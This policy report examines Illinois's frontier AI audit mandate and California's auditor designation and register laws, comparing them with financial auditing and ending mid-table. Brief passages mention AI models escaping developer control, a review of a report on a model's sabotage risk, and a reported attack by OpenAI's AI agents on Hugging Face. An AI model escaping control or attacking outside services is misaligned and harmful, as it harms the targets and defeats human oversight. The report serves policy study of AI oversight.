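# State Mandates for Frontier AI Safety Audits Without National Standards or Certified Auditors

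## What a safety audit needs in order to mean something

In a frontier AI safety audit, an independent auditor examines a company that builds the most capable artificial intelligence models. The auditor compares what the company did with what the law or the company's own published safety plan requires, and signs a report of the result. Companies have long bought audits of their accounts, factories and data security, but audits of AI safety are new. One American state, Illinois, now requires them. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

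As of October 2026, Illinois had the only enacted third-party audit mandate for frontier AI developers, according to the list of state and federal measures in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement, but New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software.

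### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Illinois law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training that adapts an earlier model. Only developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must be audited. Researchers often define "frontier" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Illinois compute threshold is fixed until the legislature changes it, so over time it will probably cover models that are far behind the best.

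The audits focus on catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. This definition excludes bad medical advice from a chatbot and discrimination by a hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues think that audits built around catastrophe will neglect the harms people meet more often. That is a fair complaint about scope, but it doesn't address whether the narrower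 audit can work.

### One promise and the words around it

Illinois also requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Suppose one developer's framework promises that before every release, biologists will test whether the new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The framework also promises that if the model scores above a stated threshold, the company will not release it until filters block such requests and a named executive has approved the release.

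The biologists' test is an *evaluation*, which measures what a model can or will do. An *audit* examines whether the company did what it promised. The auditor checks the release records to see whether the biologists tested the version that customers received, whether the score crossed the threshold, and whether the executive signed before the release. The two can have opposite results. A company keeps its promise if it holds back a model that does alarmingly well on the pathogen test, but breaks it by skipping the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. An auditor may use the biologists' results as evidence, or repeat the test, but a test score alone is not an audit, even when outsiders produce it.

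The auditor judges the company against *criteria*, which come from the promise itself and whatever the statute adds. If the framework had said only that the company takes biological risk seriously, no auditor could find a breach. An *auditing standard* governs how the auditor works, including how many of the year's releases to examine, whether the company's own logs are good enough evidence, and what the report must disclose. Without one, an auditor who spent a week reading company documents and an auditor who spent three months interviewing staff and rerunning tests could both report that the developer had "substantially complied", and a reader would have trouble telling the reports apart.

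The remaining terms concern the auditor. *Certification* formally confirms that a person or firm is competent to do the job, which here means being able to tell a sound pathogen test from a weak one. *Accreditation* is an authority's approval of the body that issues the certificates. *Registration* is entry on an official list, which may require passing a competence test or only filling in a form and paying a fee.

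People in the field do not keep to these meanings. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), found that auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and assurance are often used interchangeably, which leaves people expecting different things from the same exercise. This confusion matters here because developers mostly use outsiders for evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third parties who test a model's safety by a different method from the developer's, or who provide expertise and extra staff during busy periods of testing. That work is useful, but it does not show the public whether the company kept its promises.

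### The four layers under a financial audit

Financial auditing is the usual model for what AI auditing might become. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription in December and books the whole price as that year's revenue. Accounting rules are the criteria for determining how much of the money belongs to December. In the United States, these are the generally accepted accounting principles, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes. Auditing standards set out how the auditor should choose which contracts to check, when to write to the customer for confirmation, and what to do if the customer doesn't reply. The accountant responsible for the audit holds a licence, which a state board grants after examinations and supervised work and can take away. For companies listed on a stock exchange, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) later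 review a selection of audit files to see whether the auditors did the work properly. Congress added this layer only in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

An investor who reads a clean audit opinion has usually never met the auditor or seen the contracts. The investor can still give the opinion some weight because auditors follow the same rules, use the same methods and hold the same qualifications, and because someone checks their work. Together, these four layers make an audit's conclusion credible but not certain. Brundage and colleagues point to the failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and to a persistent gap between the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and the more modest job that auditors accept.

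### What exists for frontier AI

The criteria for an audit are only partly defined. The Illinois General Assembly lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it leaves the content to the company. A developer must explain how it incorporates national standards, but the United States has no national standard for catastrophic AI risk, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) found little agreement even on which risks are important. Two developers could therefore set very different thresholds for the pathogen test and both pass an audit by keeping to their own.

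ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how a company organizes its AI work. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes it as covering policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. A company can have all of these in good order even if no one has decided how much help with a pathogen its AI can safely give.

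The lack of national standards matters more for some audit items than for others. An auditor can check whether a company published its reasons within 30 days of changing its framework, as Illinois requires, without a national standard. It is far harder to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and an auditor who does so without agreed criteria is largely giving an opinion.

There is less guidance on method. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a written body of rules, but nobody has yet produced an accepted equivalent for frontier AI safety. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, that the terms were usually set in confidential one-off contracts, and that the work assessed a model at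 one point in time and seldom examined how the company made decisions. They propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves given the access and evidence behind it. One of the few pieces of work they count as an audit, at the lowest level, is a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

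In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to improve access by embedding independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, though Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Unreliable tests are a deeper problem. CDT says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. An auditing standard cannot fix that, but it could specify when auditors should distrust a test result and what they should report when no sound test exists.

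The third layer, qualified auditors, barely exists. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety, but no recognized body is ready to judge whether an auditor has it. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions exist to accredit or certify AI evaluators. The nearest thing is ISO/IEC 42006, another international standard, which sets competence rules for firms that certify AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a response to a shortage of qualified auditors in a market where hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves. An auditor who meets the standard knows how to check a management system, but the pathogen test requires different knowledge.

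California has started to build this layer. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors whose expertise the state has recognized. The Illinois duty begins the same day, so no IVO will be available by then unless California finishes early. A second California law creates a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell the kind of audit the law covers. Auditors register by supplying information and paying an annual fee, whereas accountants in California need a licence. Once registered, auditors must follow rules on independence.

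Illinois requires the company to publish a redacted audit report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those offices can read the report, but the section that creates the audit duty doesn't assign anyone to inspect how the auditor reached its conclusions. California's agency will be able to investigate alleged violations, strike an auditor off the register, and suspend or end an IVO's designation. These sanctions are real, but they depend on someone noticing a problem, whereas the PCAOB pulls files without waiting for a complaint. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI similar to the PCAOB, as do Kalkar and colleagues, who would have it examine some audits at random, some because the stakes are high, and some because of credible complaints.

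### The dispute

As of December 2026, Illinois requires audits although there are no certified auditors, California designates auditors but doesn't require audits, and no federal law does either, although bills in Congress would do both. Opponents of the Illinois mandate say standards and certified auditors should come first. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that the state's Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Legislators then tightened the wording, but the trade association TechNet still objected to the lack of national standards and certifications. Supporters answer that the mandate will lead to both, because firms have little reason to train auditors, and standards bodies little reason to hurry, until somebody has to buy an audit. *Going pro* (Ada Lovelace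 Institute, 2025) offers some support for this, finding that regulation had already supplied part of the incentive for AI assurance. Supporters also dislike the alternative, in which, as Brundage put it in *The Launch of AVERI*, only the companies certify that their guardrails are solid. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want audits soon, call a meaningful set of standards critical. The two sides disagree about whether such standards will appear before audits are required, and whether audits that start without them will improve or become a formality.

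### The choices

Anyone who drafts an audit requirement, or judges one, faces these choices, and an early answer narrows the later ones:

1. Which companies must buy an audit, how often, what the auditor may see, and who reads the report.
2. Whether the auditor checks the company against its own framework, a list in the statute, or a standard that outsiders write.
3. What method the auditor follows, and how much confidence the conclusion should give.
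4. Who may act as auditor, who confirms their competence, and what keeps them independent of the company that pays them.
5. Whether the duty should begin before standards exist, as it did in several other fields, or wait for them.
6. Whether an audit that satisfies one state should satisfy another.
7. Which of these decisions federal law should take over, and which it should leave to the states.

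## What the state laws require

Subsection 10(d) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) contains the state's whole audit mandate. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Short summaries of it tend to omit qualifying words that greatly affect what an audit will involve and who will see the result.

### Illinois: when the duty starts and what it covers

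A developer that first qualifies as large after the 2028 start date has 90 days to hire an auditor. Because the size test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2028 will qualify at the start of 2029 and have until about April 1 to hire an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for completing the audit. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

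The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started that day would have no record of compliance in Illinois to examine. The lack of a record is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because California has required very similar frameworks since January 2026 and most developers will presumably publish one document for both states. The Act also does not specify what period each audit must cover.

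The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers more than the framework. A large developer must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For the developer that promised a pathogen test before every release, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and whether the published summary matched what the biologists found.

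Other duties fall outside section 10 and so outside the audit. Section 15, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A company that hid an incident could in principle still receive a clean report. An auditor might catch the concealment, though, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must follow its framework.

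### Who can do the work

The Act doesn't define the "generally accepted auditing standards" that auditors must follow, or name a professional body whose standards would count.

The law's one example of "demonstrated competence" is experience employing or contracting with safety experts, so the test concerns a firm's hiring history more than what its people can do. A large accounting firm that had once hired two safety researchers as contractors could cite that experience, while a firm founded last month by five such researchers might find it harder to meet the test. Someone with no relevant experience would presumably fail, but the developer makes that judgment when it chooses the auditor, and no official has to confirm it. The attorney general could later argue in court that the developer never obtained the audit the law requires.

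The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", and 10(d) does not expressly ban an auditor from auditing a framework it helped to write, or from selling the developer other services at the same time. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but this helps only if readers can see that part of the report.

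### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. "Materials" plainly covers documents and test records. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model, though an auditor could argue that some materials make no sense without them. The discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, is clearer about staff because it gives auditors access to personnel.

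For security, the developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything, and demand confidentiality. These rules are reasonable, because thieves could target an auditor's laptop if it held the details of a pathogen test. But an auditor who leaves without a copy of the test results has little evidence to show how they reached their conclusion, so the clause will make it harder for Illinois to inspect audits if it ever wants to.

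### What the report contains

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit, explains how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and describes the method and the kind of information reviewed.

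The assessment of internal controls is probably the most demanding item. An auditor can check a release form to confirm that an executive signed it, but has to learn a lot about the company to judge whether that executive could have refused. The description of the auditor's method partly makes up for the missing auditing standard, because readers can at least learn whether the auditor examined one release or all of them. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible or its models are safe, or to list what the company withheld.

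### Who reads it, and how much of it

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish the redacted copy, with a high-level summary, and send it to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that.

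The two state offices may also ask for access to the report, but the Act gives it to them "with redactions". Under the text of 10(d), no official has a right to the full version. A July 2026 analysis of California's SB 813 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the Illinois bill as giving officials access to audit reports, but did not mention the redactions.

Section 15 of the Act, however, exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report or auditor's working papers held by the attorney general or the agency. Legislators evidently expected some of these documents to reach the state. The Act provides no procedure for this, but a company might volunteer them, or the attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit.

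This seems to be the weakest point in the Illinois design. If an auditor found that a company's filter against pathogen requests didn't work, publishing the finding would help anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw, so the company could properly redact it on public safety grounds. But the same redaction would apply to the copy sent to the emergency management agency, which most needs to know. Legislators could have avoided this by allowing redactions only in the public copy.

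### Penalties, and the missing supervisor

A developer that fails to obtain an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

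An unfavorable audit report isn't itself a violation, but it may document one, since the developer is liable for breaking its own framework. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless or false report faces no fine under the Act, though other laws might apply.

None of the Act's substantive sections requires an agency to define the auditing standard, approve auditors or inspect their work. The Act does give the emergency management agency other duties that could help. From January 1, 2027, every large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the agency and pay a share of the cost of running the Act, so Illinois should know which developers the Act covers, and have some funding, a year before audits begin. From January 1, 2029, the agency must also report annually to the legislature and the governor, with any changes to the Act that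 it recommends. If the first audits can't be compared with one another, the agency could use its report to ask for the power to set a standard.

### California: state-designated auditors that nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws, SB 813 on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and AB 1405 on the register of auditors, on September 9, 2026. SB 813 expressly allows developers to operate without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit, according to the chaptered text reproduced by GovBuddy. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nevertheless referred to California's new "audit requirements".

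The Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 what applicants have to submit, how it will choose IVOs, and how it will suspend or remove them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and stays free of the assessed company's control. Grounds for suspension or removal include misrepresentation in audit reports, poor record-keeping, and cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

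These requirements concern the auditor. For the audit itself, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers them when deciding whether to designate it. Two designated IVOs could therefore test the same model in quite different ways. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, beginning no sooner than 12 months after designation. These reports need not cover what it found at any company.

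A developer might still hire an IVO for its reputation or to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit performed to a standard "identified under" the enacted law as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Earlier versions of the bill, published by CalMatters, offered developers much more protection. In 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have avoided liability by proving that its model was certified (an affirmative defense). A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

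### What the August amendments removed

The version of California's SB 813 that the Assembly's privacy committee heard on July 1, 2026, would have created the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write the standards that Illinois lacks. Its seven members would have included the attorney general, representatives of AI businesses, a safety researcher and someone from the accounting profession. The commission would have written a minimum compliance standard for judging whether an AI system meets the requirements of California law, and an advanced safety standard for judging whether it goes well beyond them. Both would have needed objective criteria for questions such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and whether the remaining risk is acceptable given how people are likely to use or misuse the system.

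The commission survived the main committee hearing in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records only one change to the bill, which struck its "contingency language", apparently the clause that brought SB 813 into force only if AB 1405 also passed. The committee then sent the bill back to the Rules Committee. By August 30, when the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 37 votes to none, the bill no longer included the commission, either tier of standards, the risk criteria, a process for outside experts to propose standards, or optional pilot programs to test them. The final law instead requires working groups, which include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help the agency identify standards and choose IVOs. The agency reports the groups' findings to the legislature.

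After removing the commission, legislators made two smaller changes. One draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system meets the minimum safety and reliability requirements of state law, whereas the final text defines it as a check on the company's internal controls and processes. The change matters because a company might have excellent controls around a dangerous model. The same draft also barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. Legislators dropped that ban and allowed payment at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Allowing these payments may have been unavoidable because audits currently have no other source of money.

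The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the commission, arguing that seven people couldn't have the expertise to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare and transportation, that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years, and that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. These objections are serious, and the committee's own analysis suggested more staff and clearer rulemaking procedures in response. But the chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing had no comprehensive standards or framework for professional conduct. An opponent can consistently want standards and object to a particular body writing them, but nobody in California has a duty to write them yet.

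### The auditor register

The same agency will run the AB 1405 register, which becomes compulsory for covered audits on January 1, 2029. Covered audits are audits of the controls a company needs "for compliance with state law". It is unclear whether "state law" includes the law of another state, such as Illinois.

An auditor registers by supplying contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits against, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes this information next to a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Developers comparing auditors can then see which ones name a standard.

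The rules on conduct are more detailed than those in Illinois. According to the text on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not audit its own work, including any system or control it materially helped to design. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Individual auditors may not discuss a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped this rule. The audit team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, and the agency may add further professional standards on competence and independence. Illinois gave its agency no comparable instruction or power in 10(d).

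California's legislators were also more open about the possible lack of audit standards. They require a registered auditor to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Illinois Act has no such qualification. In California, the report must also state the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If an Illinois audit did fall under AB 1405, the duty to keep documents could conflict with a developer's right to stop its auditor from keeping copies.

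The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds a violation by an accountant, the state accountancy board investigates. The agency must give anyone else notice and a chance to fix the problem before removing them from the register.

California requires less disclosure than Illinois. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company that paid for it, and no one has to publish the report or send it to the state.

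### Audit clauses that didn't survive

California considered an audit mandate for frontier developers before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for those audits, a requirement the Illinois Act lacks. Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, as the privacy committee recounted in its analysis *SB 53* (2025). Independent assessment was one of the group's main recommendations, according to Senator McNerney's office.

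California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An earlier version would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols, and to send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also lost its audit clause before becoming law.

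Audit requirements have also failed in California bills on other kinds of AI. Legislators removed them from SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and from SB 503, a bill on bias in healthcare AI. AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, contained an audit clause in one version and was vetoed. By July 2026 the state had enacted no independent audit requirement for AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply, and how to ensure that auditors are independent and competent. The committee based this conclusion largely on the trade groups' letter of opposition, and opponents of a law don't always give their strongest reasons in public. Still, the conclusion fits what California did next, which was to set aside an audit requirement for the time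 being and begin building the supply of auditors.

### Virginia and Connecticut: study first

Virginia has been more cautious. Its 2026 law, HB 797, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors, by either an existing agency or a new one, and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Licensing would go further than either California law because an unlicensed auditor presumably could not practice, while an auditor in California can register without passing any test. Connecticut has also chosen to study the matter before imposing a duty.

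A study gives an auditing firm little reason to hire, because it may lead to a licence but doesn't create any customers. Virginia's approach could still help other states if its licensing rules are ready when the first Illinois audits show what auditors find difficult.

### The Assure Act

California's legislature may return to compulsory oversight in 2027. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents the bill as a stronger version of SB 53. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. Large developers would also have to accept "embedded evaluators" whom the state assigns.

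In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor and limits what the auditor may write down, and the auditor reports only on past events. Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluator, who could observe a bad release decision from inside the company as it happens. The state, rather than the developer, would then have to find qualified evaluators, who are in short supply.

The bill would also cover different developers, because its strictest rules apply to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, while Illinois uses a revenue test. A laboratory that trains very capable models but sells almost nothing would escape the Illinois mandate and fall under AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

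Bauer-Kahan's office justifies AB 1 partly by pointing to gaps in SB 53. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The office says it is unclear whether that or any other incident of the past year met the threshold for reporting to the government. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the companies' voluntary accounts. The bill would require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and let the state's emergency services office issue orders to contain an incident.

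The bill's prospects look better than those of earlier attempts. Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that the state attorney general is a sponsor, which happens only a few times a year. But SB 53 and SB 813 both lost important provisions late in the legislative process, and the session does not begin in earnest until January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The provision for embedded evaluators may still be changed or removed.

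The table compares the states as of December 2026.

| State | Duty to undergo an audit | What the auditor checks against | Who approves auditors | Who receives the report | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, yearly, for large frontier developers | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer chooses | The public, the attorney general and the emergency management agency, all with redactions | Developer disclosures from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
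| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | No | Controls needed to comply with state law; no state audit standard | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs; other auditors only register | The audited company | Rules for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028; register by January 1, 2029 |
| California (AB 1, a bill) | No yearly audit like that in Illinois; state-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Requirements of the bill | The state assigns evaluators | Not yet settled | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
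| New York | No; the RAISE Act lost its audit clause | None | Nobody | None | No audit date |
| Virginia | No | None yet | Nobody yet; a state commission is studying licences | None | Possible licensing bill in early 2027 |
| Connecticut | No; study first | None yet | Nobody yet | None | No audit date |

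## Choosing what the company is audited against

An auditor can judge an AI developer against the developer's own published framework, the statute's requirements, or a safety standard written by outsiders. Illinois combines the framework and the statute, because auditors check compliance with section 10 of the Act, which also requires the developer to follow its own framework. Outside standards matter only if the developer writes them into that framework.

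### What a clean report would prove

A clean report against the developer's own framework shows that it kept its promise to run a pathogen test before every release, but not whether its threshold is sensible. A company could set the threshold so high that no model would ever cross it, and still pass the audit every year.

A clean report on the statute's other requirements mostly shows that the company has published the required documents. Some of what those documents must contain, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, has little to do with catastrophic risk. The most valuable requirement to audit is probably the ban on materially false or misleading statements about that risk, because the auditor has to compare the company's public claims with what its staff found.

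An outside standard could support a stronger conclusion: that the company's safeguards are good enough by a measure it didn't choose. Readers could also compare two developers, since both would face the same threshold. But if the standard covered only committees and record-keeping, a company could meet it even if its pathogen test were useless. If the standard named particular tests, it would need frequent revision as models improved.

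There is still a reasonable case for starting with the company's own framework. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi 2026), California's SB 53, which inspired the Illinois law, lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify the results. Rules set too early could entrench policies that don't work. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice may be the most important one for auditors, because a framework with little detail gives them little to verify.

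### The accountants' test

Accountants have long had to decide when a subject is definite enough to audit. Their rules on attestation cover reports on matters other than financial statements, including compliance with laws. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an accountant may take on such work only with reason to believe that suitable criteria exist and that readers can see them. Suitable criteria have four attributes:

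- **Relevance:** they bear on the subject.
- **Objectivity:** they are free from bias.
- **Measurability:** they allow reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words.
- **Completeness:** they leave out no relevant factor that would change the conclusion.

Criteria ordinarily qualify if they come from an expert group that consults the public on its drafts. A client may write its own criteria, but the accountant then has to check them against the four attributes. Two companies may use different criteria for the same thing. The PCAOB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolved every complaint and another by repeat purchases over the next three months. So a proper audit is possible in Illinois even though each developer writes its own criteria.

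Measurability is the hardest attribute to satisfy. Competent people who apply the same criterion should ordinarily get materially similar results. If a criterion is too subjective or vague for that, the accountant should turn down the work and may not offer a less thorough review instead.

It is unclear whether these rules bind an Illinois auditor, who need not be an accountant. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which wrote the original text, has also replaced its own version with one that builds on an international assurance standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. The test is still useful because it separates the parts of section 10 that an auditor can check from the parts that call for an opinion.

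Auditors can easily check the duties about documents and deadlines. The ban on false statements takes more judgment, since the auditor must decide what is "materially" misleading and whether the company spoke in good faith, but accountants routinely make such judgments. The required assessment of internal controls is harder to carry out. Auditors judge a listed company's financial controls against a published framework, but the Illinois General Assembly asks for a detailed assessment of the developer's controls, including the "empowerment" of senior staff, without giving any criterion for how much power is enough.

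Whether a developer's framework is suitable to audit against depends partly on the conclusion it has to support. Suppose it covers pathogens thoroughly but has only one sentence on cyberattacks. It is complete enough for an auditor to conclude that the company followed it, but not that the company manages catastrophic risk well, because the missing detail on cyberattacks could change that conclusion. The framework is also objective enough only for the narrower conclusion, since a company that picks its own threshold has an interest in picking one it can meet. An Illinois auditor should therefore conclude only whether the company followed its framework. A company that advertised the report as proof of safety might be making a misleading statement under the Act.

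A developer may redact parts of its published framework to protect trade secrets or public safety, so the auditor might see a pathogen threshold that the public can't. Under the PCAOB's rules, an accountant should restrict a report to the people who have access to the criteria, but Illinois requires the developer to publish the audit report. The accountant might therefore have to leave the redacted threshold out of the public conclusion.

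### One promise, written twice

Here is an invented commitment of a kind that would be easy to put in a framework:

> We take biological risk seriously and carry out appropriate testing before significant releases.

And here is the same commitment in a form that an auditor can check, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> Before we release a new or further-trained frontier model, at least five biologists who do not report to the product team will run our pathogen test on the exact version that customers will receive. If novices using the model complete more than 20 percent of the steps, we will not release it until our filters block at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests that the filter team has not seen and the chief safety officer has signed the approval.

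With the vague version, the auditor could ask what tests the company ran and why it thought they were appropriate. If the company had tested two of its seven releases, it could reply that the other five weren't significant. An auditor who disagreed would be relying on a personal idea of what is significant, and the next auditor might have a different one. The auditor could report little more than that the company did some testing. An accountant following the PCAOB's rules would decline to give any conclusion on this commitment.

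With the precise version, the auditor would ask for a list of the year's releases, preferably from the system that delivers models to customers, because the safety team's own list might omit a release that the team never heard about. The auditor would then request:

- digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions, to show whether they match
- the biologists' qualifications and reporting lines
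- the raw scores
- the filter results, with evidence that the filter team hadn't seen the requests
- the signed approval and its date

The auditor might find that the company tested a model and then trained it for another eleven days, so that customers received a version nobody had tested. The auditor might also find that the filters blocked only 97 percent of the requests, or that the executive signed the day after the release. Another auditor with the same records would find the same deviations, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for them.

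A precise promise isn't necessarily a good one. The records can't show whether 20 percent is a safe threshold, or whether the test reflects what a real attacker would need. But a specific number lets outside biologists argue that it is too high, which would be difficult if the promise said only "appropriate".

### NetChoice's objection

In written testimony to an Illinois House committee in May 2026, the trade association NetChoice argued that no auditor could certify compliance with terms the bill left undefined, so the audits would become "theater" (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The table compares the terms NetChoice quoted with the text of the Act.

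| Term NetChoice quoted | Its objection | In the enacted Act? | Does the objection survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
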